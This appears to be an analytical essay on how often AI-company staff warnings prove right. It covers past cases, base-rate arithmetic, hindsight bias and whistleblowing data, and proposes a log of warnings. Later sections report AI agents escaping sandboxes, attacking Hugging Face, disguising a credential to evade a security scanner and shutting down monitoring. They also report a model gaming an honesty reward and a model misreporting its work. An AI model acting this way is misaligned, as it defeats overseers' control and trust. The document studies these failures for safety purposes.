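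The objections at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came before a much larger incident. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, used xAI's Grok chatbot to turn photographs of women and some children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could be used to make sexual images of children or celebrities. CNN had reported in January that Musk was unhappy with restrictions on Grok's image generator.

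Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that it produced images only when users asked for them. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. If the Post's account is right, the warning came true almost exactly, because staff had named the product, the misuse and the likely victims. They were reportedly concerned about what the tools would allow, although a developer could also reduce the danger by training the model differently.

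### Warnings that were wrong or hard to judge

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. Its staff feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse on a large scale, so the company withheld the full version, though it admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

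OpenAI heeded this warning by delaying GPT-2, but the warning can still be checked because the company eventually released the model. Two graduate students had also published their own copy in August. The widespread abuse that OpenAI feared did not follow, so the warning was wrong about GPT-2, although the delay may have helped people prepare. The broader concern about language models still looks reasonable, because later models have made deceptive text much easier to produce.

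Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's conversational model, LaMDA, for discriminatory language. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing that the model was sentient. Google said its ethicists and technical experts had reviewed the claim and found that the evidence did not support it. The Washington Post and others reported that Google put him on leave after he took his concerns outside the company, and fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

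His main evidence was that LaMDA talked about its feelings and its fear of being switched off. But a model that has learned from human writing would probably say such things whether or not it felt anything. If the words are about equally likely in both cases, they should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it has feelings. Google was therefore right that his evidence was weak. There is still no agreed test for sentience in a machine, so no one can yet show conclusively that he was wrong.

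It is unclear whether the warning about Q* existed at all. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters' sources linked the letter to Q*, a project that could solve some school-level mathematics problems, and said the letter was one factor in Altman's dismissal. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Verge then quoted a person who said the board never received one. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, still cited the Reuters article in the footnotes of a letter to Altman.

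OpenAI did not confirm the report, although Altman, who soon returned as chief executive, referred to an "unfortunate leak" when The Verge asked him about Q*. An outside law firm later reviewed his dismissal for the company, which said the review had found that the board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Reuters later reported that Q* had become the project known as Strawberry, which led to the reasoning models OpenAI began releasing in September 2024. If a letter existed, its writers may have been right that the research was important. Without the text, nobody can tell what harm they predicted or whether it has happened.

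### How few of the warnings were about a training method

No employee in these cases is known to have told a manager that a particular training method would cause a particular failure. OpenAI's advice about Bing comes closest, but it was about the amount of training. The letter about Q*, if it exists, might have discussed a method.

The best candidate is a lesser-known warning that preceded the sycophantic ChatGPT of 2025. ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a press report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on which of two responses users preferred. Some employees had warned against overusing these signals, but engineers continued to rely on them in later updates. The warning named a method, but we would need to know when the employees gave it and how specifically they described the danger to judge how good a prediction it was.

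One likely reason for the shortage is that researchers argue about training methods every day, and outsiders rarely see a disagreement in a technical meeting as a warning. Newspapers can explain a shocking image or a launch party much more easily. Employees may therefore object to training more often than the public record shows, and there is little public evidence of how often they are right.

| Case | Who warned of what | Company's response | What followed | About training? | Verdict |
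|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, from before late 2022 | Employees: outsiders could easily get at its technology | Some restrictions; large push in 2026 | Outside researchers reached internal code | No | Borne out |
| Aschenbrenner's memo, 2023 | A researcher: China could steal OpenAI's secrets | Reprimand, by his account; later fired him but denied the memo was the cause | Breaches, but no known Chinese theft | No | Undecidable |
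| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Leike and his team: too few resources to prepare for future models | Refused requests for chips; disbanded the team | Shortage well supported; larger danger untested | Indirectly | Undecidable |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Employees: too little time | Kept the launch date; promised more time in future | OpenAI admitted the timing was squeezed; no known catastrophe | No | Borne out on the rush only |
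| Bing chatbot, 2023 | OpenAI: more training needed to avoid bizarre answers | Microsoft launched, then limited conversations | Threats and declarations of love | Yes, the amount | Borne out |
| Bard, 2023 | Reviewers: inaccurate and dangerous answers | Limited release with disclaimers | Inaccurate answers; no well-documented injury | No | Borne out on accuracy only |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Jones: violent and sexualised images | Referred him to OpenAI; later blocked some requests | CNBC produced similar images | No | Borne out |
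| Grok, before 2026 | Safety staff: sexual images of children and celebrities | Added limits after the scandal | Sexualised images on a huge scale | No | Borne out |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI staff: mass-produced fake text | Released it in stages | No strong evidence of misuse by the full release | No | Not borne out |
| LaMDA, 2022 | Lemoine: the model was sentient | Rejected the claim; fired him over confidentiality | No accepted test | No | Undecidable, on weak evidence |
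| Q*, 2023 | Researchers, reportedly: a discovery could threaten humanity | Did not confirm the report | Reasoning models; letter never published | Unknown | Undecidable |

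## How often do internal warnings prove right?

Nobody outside the frontier developers knows how often their staff's warnings prove right, and the companies may not know either. No public dataset appears to give the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. To calculate these, a researcher would need a list of every training run, test and release, including the uneventful ones, and a record of who objected to each. The known cases can't replace such a list, because most of them became public only after someone leaked a document, left the company or gave an interview.

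Still, simple arithmetic can show what would follow from plausible rates, and companies in other industries have counted their internal reports for years.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose developers carry out 1,000 training runs, and 5% of them end in a serious incident. Staff warn before 60% of the runs that end in one (the hit rate) and 20% of the runs that don't (the false-alarm rate).

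| | Serious incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff warned | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Nobody warned | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of warnings that come true, is 30 out of 220, or about 14%. A warning therefore nearly triples the estimated risk of a run, from a baseline of 5%. A manager who looked back over these runs might still decide that his staff worry too much, because about six warnings in seven came to nothing. When nobody objects, the risk falls to 20 out of 780, or 2.6%.

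In general, if *b* is the share of runs that end in an incident, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Thinking in odds is often easier. A warning multiplies the odds of an incident by *h*/*f*, here 60/20, or 3. The odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, which is again a probability of 14%.

Precision therefore depends heavily on how common incidents are, which has nothing to do with how perceptive the staff are. If only 1% of runs ended badly, the same staff would give 6 correct warnings and 198 false alarms. Their precision would drop to about 3%, but a run that drew a warning would still be nearly three times as likely to end badly as the average run. But if staff objected to 60% of safe runs as well as 60% of bad ones, *h*/*f* would be 1, and the manager would learn nothing from a warning, however many incidents had followed earlier warnings.

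### When is a warning worth acting on?

Suppose a pause costs 1 unit and an incident it would prevent costs 20. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the risk of an incident is above 5%. Pausing after all 220 warnings would cost 220 and prevent 30 incidents, saving 600. Pausing the other 780 runs would cost 780 and prevent 20 incidents, saving only 400. The company should therefore pause when staff warn and carry on when they don't, even though 190 of its 220 pauses would prove unnecessary.

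The result depends heavily on whether a pause would prevent the incident. After OpenAI made repairs in early July, its agents were back on the internet within hours of the tests resuming. If a pause prevented only a third of incidents, pausing after every warning would cost 220 and save 200, so the manager would be right to refuse.

He could also choose a check that costs a tenth as much as a pause. If it leads the company to prevent half of the incidents, it is worth doing at any risk above 1%. Even the runs nobody objected to had a 2.6% risk, so the company should check every run without waiting for a complaint.

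People who agree about the risk can also disagree about the threshold for pausing, because some of the harm from an incident falls on outsiders, as Hugging Face found. A regulator who counts all the harm would want a pause above 5%, while a company that expected to bear only a quarter of it would set its threshold at 20%. If the engineer's warning raised the risk to 14%, the regulator would want a pause and the company would carry on, though neither had misjudged the engineer.

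### Why published warnings look so accurate

Newspaper readers see a different sample from the one in the table, because reporters look for old warnings mainly after something has gone wrong. Suppose the press reports all 30 warnings that preceded incidents and 5 of the other 190. Of the 35 warnings readers see, 30 preceded incidents, so precision appears to be 86% instead of 14%. This can happen even if no reporter makes a mistake and no employee exaggerates.

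The real record is similar. Of the eleven older warnings at OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI, seven can be judged, and six of those (also 86%) were at least partly right. The exact match is a coincidence, but one would expect a figure this high whether staff were excellent forecasters or mediocre ones whose successes made the news.

Famous warnings in other fields have the same problem. People remember the engineers who objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but hardly anyone could name an engineer who objected before a launch that went well. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* describes the man who tried for nine years to alert the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. The SEC should have listened to him, but to decide how seriously to take the next such warning, it would also need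 to know how many similar warnings had accused honest fund managers.

After something goes wrong, even a thorough and fair search of a company's files would usually turn up a warning that seems to fit. If staff have 20 standing concerns, about monitoring, staffing, data, deadlines and so on, and each has an independent 10% chance of seeming to fit whatever goes wrong next, the chance that none fits is 0.9^20, or about 12%. At least one will fit the other 88% of the time, and someone can then truthfully write that the company had been warned. Real concerns overlap, which lowers this figure, but a large company probably has many more than 20. Specific concerns are much less likely to fit by luck. If each of the 20 had only a 1% chance, at least one would fit about 18% of the time.

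### Hindsight bias

Knowing how things turned out also changes how people read an old warning. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group saw four possible outcomes without learning which had happened, and gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Another group read the same passage with a sentence added saying the British had won. Asked how likely each outcome had been in light of the passage, they gave a British victory 57.2%.

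Fischhoff falsely told other groups that the war had ended in one of the other ways, and they too thought the outcome they had read about was more likely. He ran six versions of the experiment using four events. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it more probable than people who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Something similar could easily happen when people reread old emails.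 A complaint about weak monitoring looks crucial after agents escape from a test, but it would look like routine grumbling if the next disaster were a theft by a foreign spy.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. Telling incident investigators to ignore hindsight may therefore not be enough.

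The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful replication, of the original study's second experiment, had 890 participants and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. So it would be a mistake to correct for hindsight by subtracting a fixed number of points from one's judgement of an old warning.

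A better approach is to ask people who don't know the outcome. An investigator could mix the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May with oddities from harmless runs, then ask engineers who had never heard of the attack which items needed attention. These engineers would be hard to find now, and that is a good reason to record judgements before anything goes wrong.

### What other industries have counted

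The largest body of evidence comes from the hotlines and websites through which staff report problems to their employers. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports submitted to more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, the opposite of what one would expect if reports simply reflected how bad things were.

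Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the study. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of a reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Their explanation is that reports let managers deal with problems before they become expensive.

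That may be right, but the study can't prove it. The researchers controlled for related differences between firms, but a well-run firm might both encourage reports and stay out of court for reasons they couldn't measure. They also couldn't read the reports. Over half concerned human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination, while 8.1% concerned workplace safety and 0.7% accounting. Because the result concerns the number of reports a firm receives, it doesn't show how often they are correct. For a frontier developer, it suggests that a large number of warnings isn't in itself a bad sign, and that a lack of objections from staff isn't reassuring.

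NAVEX, which supplied those data, also publishes how often investigators confirm a report. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. In the median organisation, investigators found 44% of allegations correct or partly correct, compared with 46% the year before. The median was 50% when people gave their names and 34% when they didn't. Investigators confirmed 69% of all reports about product quality and safety, the category closest to an engineer's warning about a model, and 16% of all reports about retaliation.

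These rates are much higher than the 14% in the worked example, but most of these reports are about things that have already happened, which are easier to check. An investigator can find out whether a worker skipped a safety inspection, for example, by looking at the records and asking the worker. When an engineer warns that a new reward will teach a model to deceive its users, there is nothing to inspect yet, and there may be no previous model similar enough to settle the question.

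The rates also depend on how cases are counted. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. If an organisation confirmed 44 reports, rejected 56 and set aside another 50 as unclear, NAVEX's method would give a rate of 44%, although the organisation had confirmed only 29% of the reports it received. Investigators would probably lack the information to settle a large share of warnings about AI. Rates also varied from 8% to 83% across the middle 80% of organisations, so the median is a poor guide to the rate at OpenAI.

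Research on fraud comes closer to measuring a hit rate. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and screened out those that involved small firms, were dismissed, settled for little or were otherwise probably frivolous or unsuitable, leaving 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. In healthcare, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered, the employees' share was 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

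This suggests that ordinary employees often know about trouble that the official watchdogs miss, and that how often they speak up depends partly on what they stand to gain. But the 17% figure doesn't measure how often internal warnings prove right, because it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and cases where an employee told her manager without result and a journalist later exposed the fraud. The sample also deliberately excludes false accusations, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. And people who commit fraud usually know about it, whereas people building a dangerous model may not know it is dangerous.

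Sherron Watkins is famous as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because its reporting had already started the scandal. A sample described in ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) suggests that such late warnings may be common. Of 148 cases in which someone blew the whistle on financial misconduct, only 13 came before the regulator had started looking. The other 135 may have been very useful to investigators, but they didn't alert the regulator. Some of these people may have complained to their employers earlier, which is a reason to use the date of the first complaint rather than the most public one.

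### Could benchmarks have given a better warning?

Warnings can come from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, as well as from staff. Benchmark scores are dated and don't depend on anyone speaking up or remembering events accurately. On July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It concluded that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but that nobody should have been surprised that the models were capable of the attack.

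The evidence for this is good. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, had seen Sol find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. On Epoch's index of hacking abilities, Sol and Anthropic's Mythos models were far above the earlier trend. Epoch was writing after the event, so it could have chosen the tests that best matched what happened, but several separate groups had obtained similar results.

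These scores would have given a manager a weaker reason to stop a particular test. A model that can break into a network may never try to, and a high score applies equally to every run that uses the model. In the worked example, a benchmark can show that the 5% should be 10% for every run, but it can't show which runs are dangerous. Identifying those requires knowledge of how the company has set up a run and who is watching it, which the two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring were in a position to have.

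One item in Epoch's article came closer to predicting the behaviour itself. The institute had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task and tried to get into the testing system, which set off a security alert. In July, OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks and targeted the system that scored them. An employee who knew about the earlier case, the benchmark scores and the lack of monitoring on the research runs could have given a much better warning than any one of those facts provided alone. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

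### Which warnings deserve more weight?

The manager can compare warnings by the ratio *h*/*f*, which is how many times more likely a person would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it weren't. By this measure, a general complaint that the company moves too fast should barely change his mind.

First-hand evidence usually makes a warning a stronger signal of risk. If an engineer reads a hundred transcripts and finds the model tampering with its tests in nine, she is reporting something she would be unlikely to find in a harmless run. She can also show her manager the nine transcripts, so the warning depends less on her honesty and judgement.

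However, Stubben and Welch report in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that managers were 47.7% more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones. If they confirmed 40 out of 100 first-hand reports, for example, they would confirm about 59 out of 100 second-hand ones. One likely reason is that people file petty complaints on their own behalf but rarely on someone else's. Another is that people who saw the wrongdoing may have taken part in it and be afraid to speak.

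But managers decide which reports to confirm, so the figure partly measures what managers believe. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) describes later experiments in which managers suspected people with first-hand complaints of acting in their own interest. That suspicion makes some sense when the complaint is about a supervisor, but less when an engineer objects to a reward function, since she seldom has anything to gain. Preferring rumours about a training run to the transcripts would therefore be a mistake, though a manager shouldn't dismiss a concern only because it is second-hand.

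A warning is more useful when it explains how the harm would come about, because it is less likely to fit an unrelated accident by luck and the manager knows where to look. However, detail can make a story more convincing without making it more likely. "The model will learn to hide its cheating and then sabotage our safety research" can't be more probable than "the model will learn to hide its cheating". The manager should give credit for the steps the engineer can support and investigate the rest.

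Agreement between several people is strong evidence if they reached their views separately. In the worked example, suppose two engineers each have a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, and their errors are unrelated. Both would warn before 18 of the 50 bad runs and 38 of the 950 safe ones, so when both warn, the risk is 18 out of 56, or 32%. If the second engineer is only repeating the first, the risk stays at 14%, the same as after one warning. A petition with a thousand signatures may contain a thousand separate judgements or only a few, and the manager can learn more by asking two signatories what they saw than by counting names.

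The most valuable feature of a warning is probably a prediction that someone can check before any harm occurs. For example, the engineer might predict that the model will start editing its own tests in more than 5% of coding tasks within two weeks. Suppose such a prediction comes true in 80% of the runs that are heading for an incident and in 20% of the others. Of the 220 runs with a warning, it would come true in 62, of which 24 would end badly, a risk of 39%. Of the other 158, 6 would end badly, a risk of 4%. The check therefore moves the risk from 14% to either well above the 5% threshold for a pause or just below it, so the manager no longer has to decide how much to trust the engineer.

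### A log that would measure reliability

A developer could replace most of these invented numbers with real ones by keeping a dated log. Whenever somebody raised a concern about a training run, a test or a release, the company would record what the person expected to happen, how, by when, and how likely they thought it was. It would also record what evidence the person had seen, whether they had talked to anyone else who raised the same concern, and how the manager responded and why. People could add to an entry later but not edit it.

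The log would also have to cover runs that nobody objected to. Without them, the company could calculate what share of its warnings proved right, but not how many incidents happened without a warning. The log should also include routine disagreements about training methods from technical meetings.

After a fixed period, someone who had no part in the original decision would judge whether each warning had come true. To test how lenient the judge was, the company could mix in warnings that staff had written about other runs. If the judge matched 10% of these decoys to the incident, the company would know how often a warning matches by chance and could discount the real matches accordingly.

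Warnings that the company acted on need to be assessed separately, because the harm might not have occurred even if the company had ignored them. Sometimes engineers could test such a warning by training a small, isolated copy of the model in the disputed way and checking whether the predicted fault appeared. If little was at stake, the company could also randomly choose which warnings to act on immediately and which to monitor closely for a week first, then compare the results, though it couldn't do this with warnings about a catastrophe.

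The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already publishes similar but simpler data on the safety allegations it receives from people outside the agency. Its *Allegations Annual Reports* go back to 1999. Its tables give the number of allegations at each site, and *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* gives the number the NRC confirmed. The NRC received 49 allegations about the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia between January 2022 and June 2026. It lists 10 as substantiated, or about one in five, though it may still be reviewing the latest ones.

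Counts like these can also show where people are afraid to speak up. The NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* singled out two plants for the number of allegations they had generated. At one, Saint Lucie in Florida, the commission confirmed complaints of a "chilled work environment" in the operations department, meaning staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns. Frontier developers could publish similar yearly totals, by type of concern, without naming employees or revealing how they train their models.

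Companies may not want to keep or publish a count of internal warnings. Stubben and Welch point out that managers can see a reporting system as a liability because it leaves a digital trail that a court could demand. Publishing the count would also tempt a company to discourage warnings if outsiders treated a high number as a sign of danger, and some employees might log every passing doubt to protect themselves. Asking employees for a probability with each warning would help with this over-reporting, since anyone who regularly wrote 50% and was right one time in twenty would soon have a visible record of overestimating the risk.

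A company would need a long time to learn much about disasters from the log. Even with the 50 incidents in the worked example, a measured hit rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 5 incidents, the margin would be about 43 points, making the estimate nearly useless. Smaller failures are far more common, so a company could start with predictions about reward hacking, broken test environments and alerts that monitors miss. Within a few months, it might know which of its teams tend to be right about those.

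## Why are some warnings acted on and others overruled?

Warnings that companies acted on are harder to find than those they overruled, because when nothing bad follows, there is no accident to investigate and little reason for anyone to leak emails. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described several decisions to stop or hold back work on a model in enough detail to show what had persuaded them. In most of these cases, the company had already seen a model misbehave.

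### What made OpenAI and Anthropic stop

In the spring of 2026, some OpenAI staff had limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, explains that earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack. But the exercise's own instructions were to post results on a public GitHub page, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them there. On another task, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner and told the user what it was doing.

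OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these, which its tests had missed. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI was responding to incidents that had already happened, and it doesn't mention anyone who had predicted them. It had restored access several weeks before it published the post, so it probably knew by early July that a persistent model would look for ways out of a sandbox. Its response was sensible but narrow, because it fixed the problem for one model in everyday internal use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests.

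OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. The model did worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Mint. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The New York Times called these problems security concerns, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described them as failures on alignment tests.

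The decision was a visible sacrifice, because OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products. But the company still had other models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models that month and was promising more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jain said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. That standard would not have prevented the July attack, since nearly all the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

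Anthropic's pause in August also followed incidents. Its Claude models had got into real computer systems during three tests, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and software in which a model practises) for several weeks and used the time to build a program that detects attempts to break out. By August 31 most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

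Anthropic also paused training, even though the incidents had all happened in tests. It suspected that faulty training environments had contributed, and it had been worried about those environments for months. In February it had noticed Mythos Preview, a model still in training, writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier copy, losing only three days of training. This is the clearest public case of a company changing how it trained a model before any known harm.

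In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Its staff were creating environments faster than it could vet them, and it had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty. Anthropic imposed the freeze partly in response to defects and partly because it expected its checks to fall further behind.

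The warning closest to a pure prediction came from Anthropic's security team, which judged in early April that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training and paused most new features. It described this after the summer's incidents, when it had an incentive to appear far-sighted. It also concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the incidents occurred.

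These few cases, all chosen and described by the companies, can't show how often each kind of evidence leads a company to act. But they suggest that an engineer who has only a prediction will find it hardest to persuade her manager. If she can turn the prediction into a test that the model fails, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra, her manager can look at the result instead of relying on her judgment.

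### Deadlines, rivals and risks without a number

The two employees who complained about monitoring before the July attack reportedly heard that the tests had to move quickly so that models could be released on time. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged the general pressure in a staff memo obtained by Wired. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, which made coordinating safety work harder than ever.

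When release cycles are shorter, a delay to address a warning takes up more of the cycle. A two-week delay takes up about 8% of a six-month cycle but about 23% of a two-month cycle. A manager who would have granted the two weeks in the first case might refuse in the second, even if they are just as concerned about safety.

Competition is another reason companies overrule warnings. The newsletter Obsolete argues that OpenAI's "incredibly reckless decisions" have to be understood in light of the company falling behind Anthropic. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to go public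 at the time, and that the pause could put their releases on different schedules.

Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it had probably already begun when the company made that statement. But Anthropic did not disclose the pause until the end of the month, when it became the second of the leading developers to reveal one (Nolan, 2026). Executives who worry about falling behind may therefore be comparing themselves with a rival that has stopped part of its own training without disclosing it.

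Managers also find it easier to justify acting on a measured benefit than on an unmeasured risk. When OpenAI launched the sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025, it had A/B tests showing that users liked the model, but only testers' impressions as evidence against it. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had measurements of both the benefit and the risk, and the safety researchers prevailed. The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult, but it was worse at staying within its instructions. Jain told the Journal that there is a trade-off between the two.

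Managers would be wrong to simply wait for a test score before acting on a warning. Anthropic's pre-release checks produced many scores, but in its later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that the checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test that gives the model a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution. An employee who had suggested this test beforehand would have had no result to show until someone agreed to run it.

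### Who is supposed to decide?

A warning can also fail without any manager rejecting it, when the people who understand it and the people who could act on it are in different parts of the company. In early July, the leaders handling OpenAI's incident response did not know about the message board that other responders had already identified.

The Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, faced a similar problem as an outsider. In September it reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. According to DT Next, the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. They responded quickly, but a company can't assume that everyone who finds a serious problem will have friends there.

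Concentrating responsibility has its own dangers. Employees told the Times that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. PYMNTS, citing CNBC, reports that Brockman has also led the ChatGPT product business since July. He therefore has the authority to delay a product for security reasons, but he is also accountable for the delay.

OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety work raises the same question. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Jain replaced him, reporting to Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as part of a long series of departures and disbanded teams. By mid-August the company had also lost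 its head of ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of safety teams (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Chen's explanation that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This has some merit, because a separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished and changing the training would take months. Safety researchers who work alongside the people designing the rewards could object while the training is still easy to change.

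The risk is that one executive now settles disagreements that two would previously have had to take to someone more senior. If Glaese decides that a concern doesn't justify a delay, her superiors may never learn that anyone disagreed. The departures don't show whether this has happened, since people leave for many reasons. The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra, less than three months after the merger, is evidence in OpenAI's favour. But that decision was about a finished model, so it doesn't show that safety staff have gained influence over training, which was the stronger argument for the merger. The merger also can't explain why OpenAI missed the signs in May and June, because it happened afterwards.

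### How repeated small failures come to seem normal

Shortly after the July attack, an OpenAI employee anonymously told TIME that sandbox escapes were nothing new and that staff tried to repair the hole each time. The employee added that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes this remark and cites Reuters' reporting that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI's spokesperson said the reports contained several inaccuracies but gave no examples.

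In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this danger the normalisation of deviance. People gradually come to accept as normal something that their own standards once treated as a fault. Each decision looks reasonable because it departs only slightly from the one before.

Her example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the design did not allow for any gas damage to them. Engineers first found such damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They studied it, judged that the seal had enough margin and kept flying. When damage appeared again, they could point to the earlier flights that had landed safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission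 that investigated the accident, noted that NASA claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eaten only a third of the way through a ring. He argued that the damage was a sign that something was wrong rather than a measure of safety, because the design called for no erosion.

Much of the popular story of the Challenger disaster, in which managers ignored engineers' warnings the night before the launch, is true. Forecasters expected a freezing night, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's team left the call to confer, and one senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving a vote to the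 engineers who still objected.

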